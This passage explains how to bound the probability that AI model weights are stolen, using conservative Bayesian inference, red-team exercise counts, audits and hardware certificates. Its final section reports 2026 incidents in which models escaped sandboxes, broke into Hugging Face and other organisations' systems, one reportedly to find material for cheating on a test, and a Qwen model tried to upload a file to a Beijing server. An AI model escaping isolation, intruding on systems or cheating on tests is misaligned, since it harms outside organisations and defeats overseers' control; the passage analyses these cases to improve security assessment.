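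Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what can be concluded from such a statement, using an approach that became known as conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full probability distribution over the unknown failure probability, which experts can rarely give. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the conservative method instead considers every distribution that fits what the expert did state and uses the one that gives the worst result.

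For the statement above, the worst distribution puts the 90 percent exactly at 0.001 and the remaining 10 percent at certain failure. The expected probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about 0.101. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Even if the expert lowered the first figure from 0.001 to zero, the result would only fall to 0.1. To support an expected probability of 0.001, the expert would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of some lower figure.

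Few people believe there is a 10 percent chance that theft is certain, so 0.101 isn't a realistic estimate. It is an upper bound, because from that one sentence a decision maker can rule out only higher probabilities. The analyst can lower the bound by asking further questions.

| What the expert states about a campaign's chance of success | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|
| 90% sure it is at most 0.001 | 0.101 |
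| 99% sure it is at most 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 90% sure it is at most 0.001, and 99% sure it is at most 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 90% sure it is at most 0.001, and certain it is at most 0.05 | 0.006 |

The claim in the second row is weaker than the one in the first, but it supports a result five times as good. Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for safety cases, where a developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with higher confidence. For rare disasters, the weaker claim will often be more useful, because most of the total probability comes from the chance that the claim is wrong.

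The method also applies to a whole fault tree. If an analyst is 95 percent sure that the worked tree's theft probability of 0.020 per campaign is not too low, the remaining 5 percent covers the chance that it is. An analyst with no view about how much too low it might be has to assume the worst case, in which the error amounts to a route that always works. The theft probability the analyst can support is then 0.95 × 0.020 + 0.05 = 0.069, the same as if the tree had a fourth path with a probability of 0.05.

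Successful tests reduce the doubt quickly. Suppose the store withstands a series of realistic, independent campaigns. For the expert who is 90 percent sure of 0.001, the worst expected probability of theft falls from 0.101 to 0.027 after one campaign, 0.005 after ten, and 0.0014 after a hundred. The first few tests matter most because they make it very unlikely that the store is extremely weak. For a developer worried about leading states, the difficulty is finding ten campaigns that resemble those states' real attacks.

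### What a passed test is worth

Red-team exercises are the nearest substitute. Without expert opinion, if the testers fail in all of ten exercises, the 95 percent upper bound on their chance of success is 26 percent. Thirty failures without a success lower the bound to about 10 percent, and reaching 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000. An exercise that imitates a serious attacker can last for weeks, so no developer could run that many.

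Testing one barrier at a time requires far fewer exercises. Suppose attackers must get through two barriers in turn to steal the weights. If each barrier's failure probability is below 0.0316, the probability that both fail is below 0.001. Showing this takes 94 failed attempts at the first barrier and another 94 at the second by testers whom the developer has placed behind the first, or 188 exercises instead of 3,000. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 percent. The barriers don't have to be independent, because the second set of tests starts from a failed first barrier. But how the first barrier failed may affect whether the second one holds. For example, a manager who can open the first door may also be able to switch off the alarm behind it, and testers whom the developer has let in wouldn't discover this.

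All these numbers assume that the exercises are independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Suppose a store is equally likely to be strong, so that a campaign succeeds with probability 0.01, or weak, so that it succeeds with probability 0.5. If ten independent exercises all fail to steal the weights, the store is almost certainly strong, and the expected chance of theft falls to about 0.011. But if one team uses the same methods each time, so that all ten exercises must have the same result, they provide no more evidence than one, and the expected chance of theft is still about 0.17. A developer who pays for ten exercises gets more evidence from several teams with different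 methods than from one team that returns every year.

Developers usually repair what the testers find and begin counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* describes a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997), who showed that it can be more cautious to keep the break-in in the count and assume the repair made no difference. If testers break in on the second exercise and then fail ten times after the repair, restarting the count gives an upper bound of 26 percent, while counting one success in twelve gives 34 percent. Assuming the repair did nothing seems harsh if it closed the only weakness, but is more reasonable if that weakness suggests there are others like it.

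Passed tests say much less about a stronger attacker. If testers at the level of a criminal syndicate get in, a leading state could presumably get in too, so their success rate is a minimum for the state. Their failure sets no maximum. To connect the two, an analyst needs a judgement about what the state can do that the testers can't. Suppose tests show that known methods work in at most 1 percent of campaigns, and experts see a 30 percent chance that the state has a method nobody has tested against. If that method might always work, the upper limit is

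0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31.

Better testing of the known methods could lower this only to 0.30.

A successful red team is more informative. *AI #192*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' products. Reading staff messages falls far short of copying weights, but a state could take the same step, and one demonstration was enough to show it was possible.

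### Audits and certificates

An audit checks whether controls are present and set up as the developer claims, so it can find ordinary mistakes that a red team might miss. Its value depends on how many of those mistakes it would catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that some important control is misconfigured, and that an audit would notice this 80 percent of the time. A clean audit then lowers the chance to about 5 percent. That figure goes out of date as the developer changes its systems. According to *La Nación*, Anthropic's chief executive has proposed that outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's and check security controls continuously. This would help keep the estimate current.

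Reports about repairs are harder to interpret. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The systems may now be much safer, or they may have contained a very large number of flaws, many of which remain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's account of the delay for security work.

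A second count would make such a figure more useful. Suppose two teams search the same systems separately. The first finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. The teams have found 140 distinct flaws, so about 60 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, since both teams will miss those. A state with time and money may find them.

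Hardware certificates cover a narrower question. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, laboratories try to defeat a product and rate the attacks by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment they require. These ratings are closer to RAND's classes of attacker than to a failure probability. A certificate also applies to one version of a product in a specified configuration, so it doesn't cover an altered chip with the same label.

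A certified product can still contain a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University showed that widely used security chips from Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys since at least 2012, although some of the products had passed Common Criteria certification. Millions of chips had the same flaw, so if someone relied on several of them, they could all fail for the same reason.

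In some industries, a standard connects certification to a probability. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which specify how much work a developer must do for a given level of risk. They note that no such standard exists for frontier AI. In industries that have one, the connection depends on experience with earlier products, and there is no comparable experience with weight stores that have faced a determined state attacker.

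### When isolation failed in 2026

AI developers use sandboxes, environments meant to keep a model away from real systems, to test how well their models can attack computers. In July 2026, models from OpenAI escaped one of these sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI reported that they then broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models.

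Anthropic had similar failures. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company's prospectus disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had said in July that the first three breaches happened during misconfigured tests, in which the models were less isolated than the company intended. A fault tree based on the design documents would not have included this weakness, because it would have given a probability for a control that wasn't fully in place.

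These cases show that such isolation can fail, but not how often, because the developers haven't published how many comparable tests they ran. Suppose isolation failed in four tests. The failure rate would be 10 percent if there were 40 tests in all, and 0.01 percent if there were 40,000. If a developer had claimed a rate of 0.1 percent, that claim would have been far too low in the first case, since a rate of 0.1 percent would produce four or more failures in 40 tests less than once in ten million times. In the second case, the claim would have been too high, because the expected number of failures at that rate would be 40.

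The analyst also has to decide what counts as a trial. A thousand runs in one misconfigured environment are closer to one trial of the configuration than to a thousand. A run in which the model never tries to leave the environment is also a weak test.

In October, after Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, the Canadian developer Cohere put the frequency of this behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that the upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the outside. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected the behaviour was a harmless leftover from training, and that critics thought Cohere's follow-up tests had steered the model towards it.

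Cohere's figure measures how often the model tried to get out, not how often the sandbox would fail to stop it. If, hypothetically, a million calls included ten attempts and the sandbox blocked all ten, the sandbox would have been tested only ten times, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26 percent. A better reason than the count to trust this sandbox is that the machine has no outside connection over which to send a file. But somebody has to check that the connection is absent, and check again whenever the system changes.

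The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft standard would depend on the same kind of isolation as sandboxes, so developers' experience with sandboxes could inform one branch of a fault tree. Developers would have to record how many separately configured environments they set up, how many had a fault when checked, how often a model or a tester tried to get out, and how many of those attempts succeeded. They could publish these counts without revealing how the environments work.
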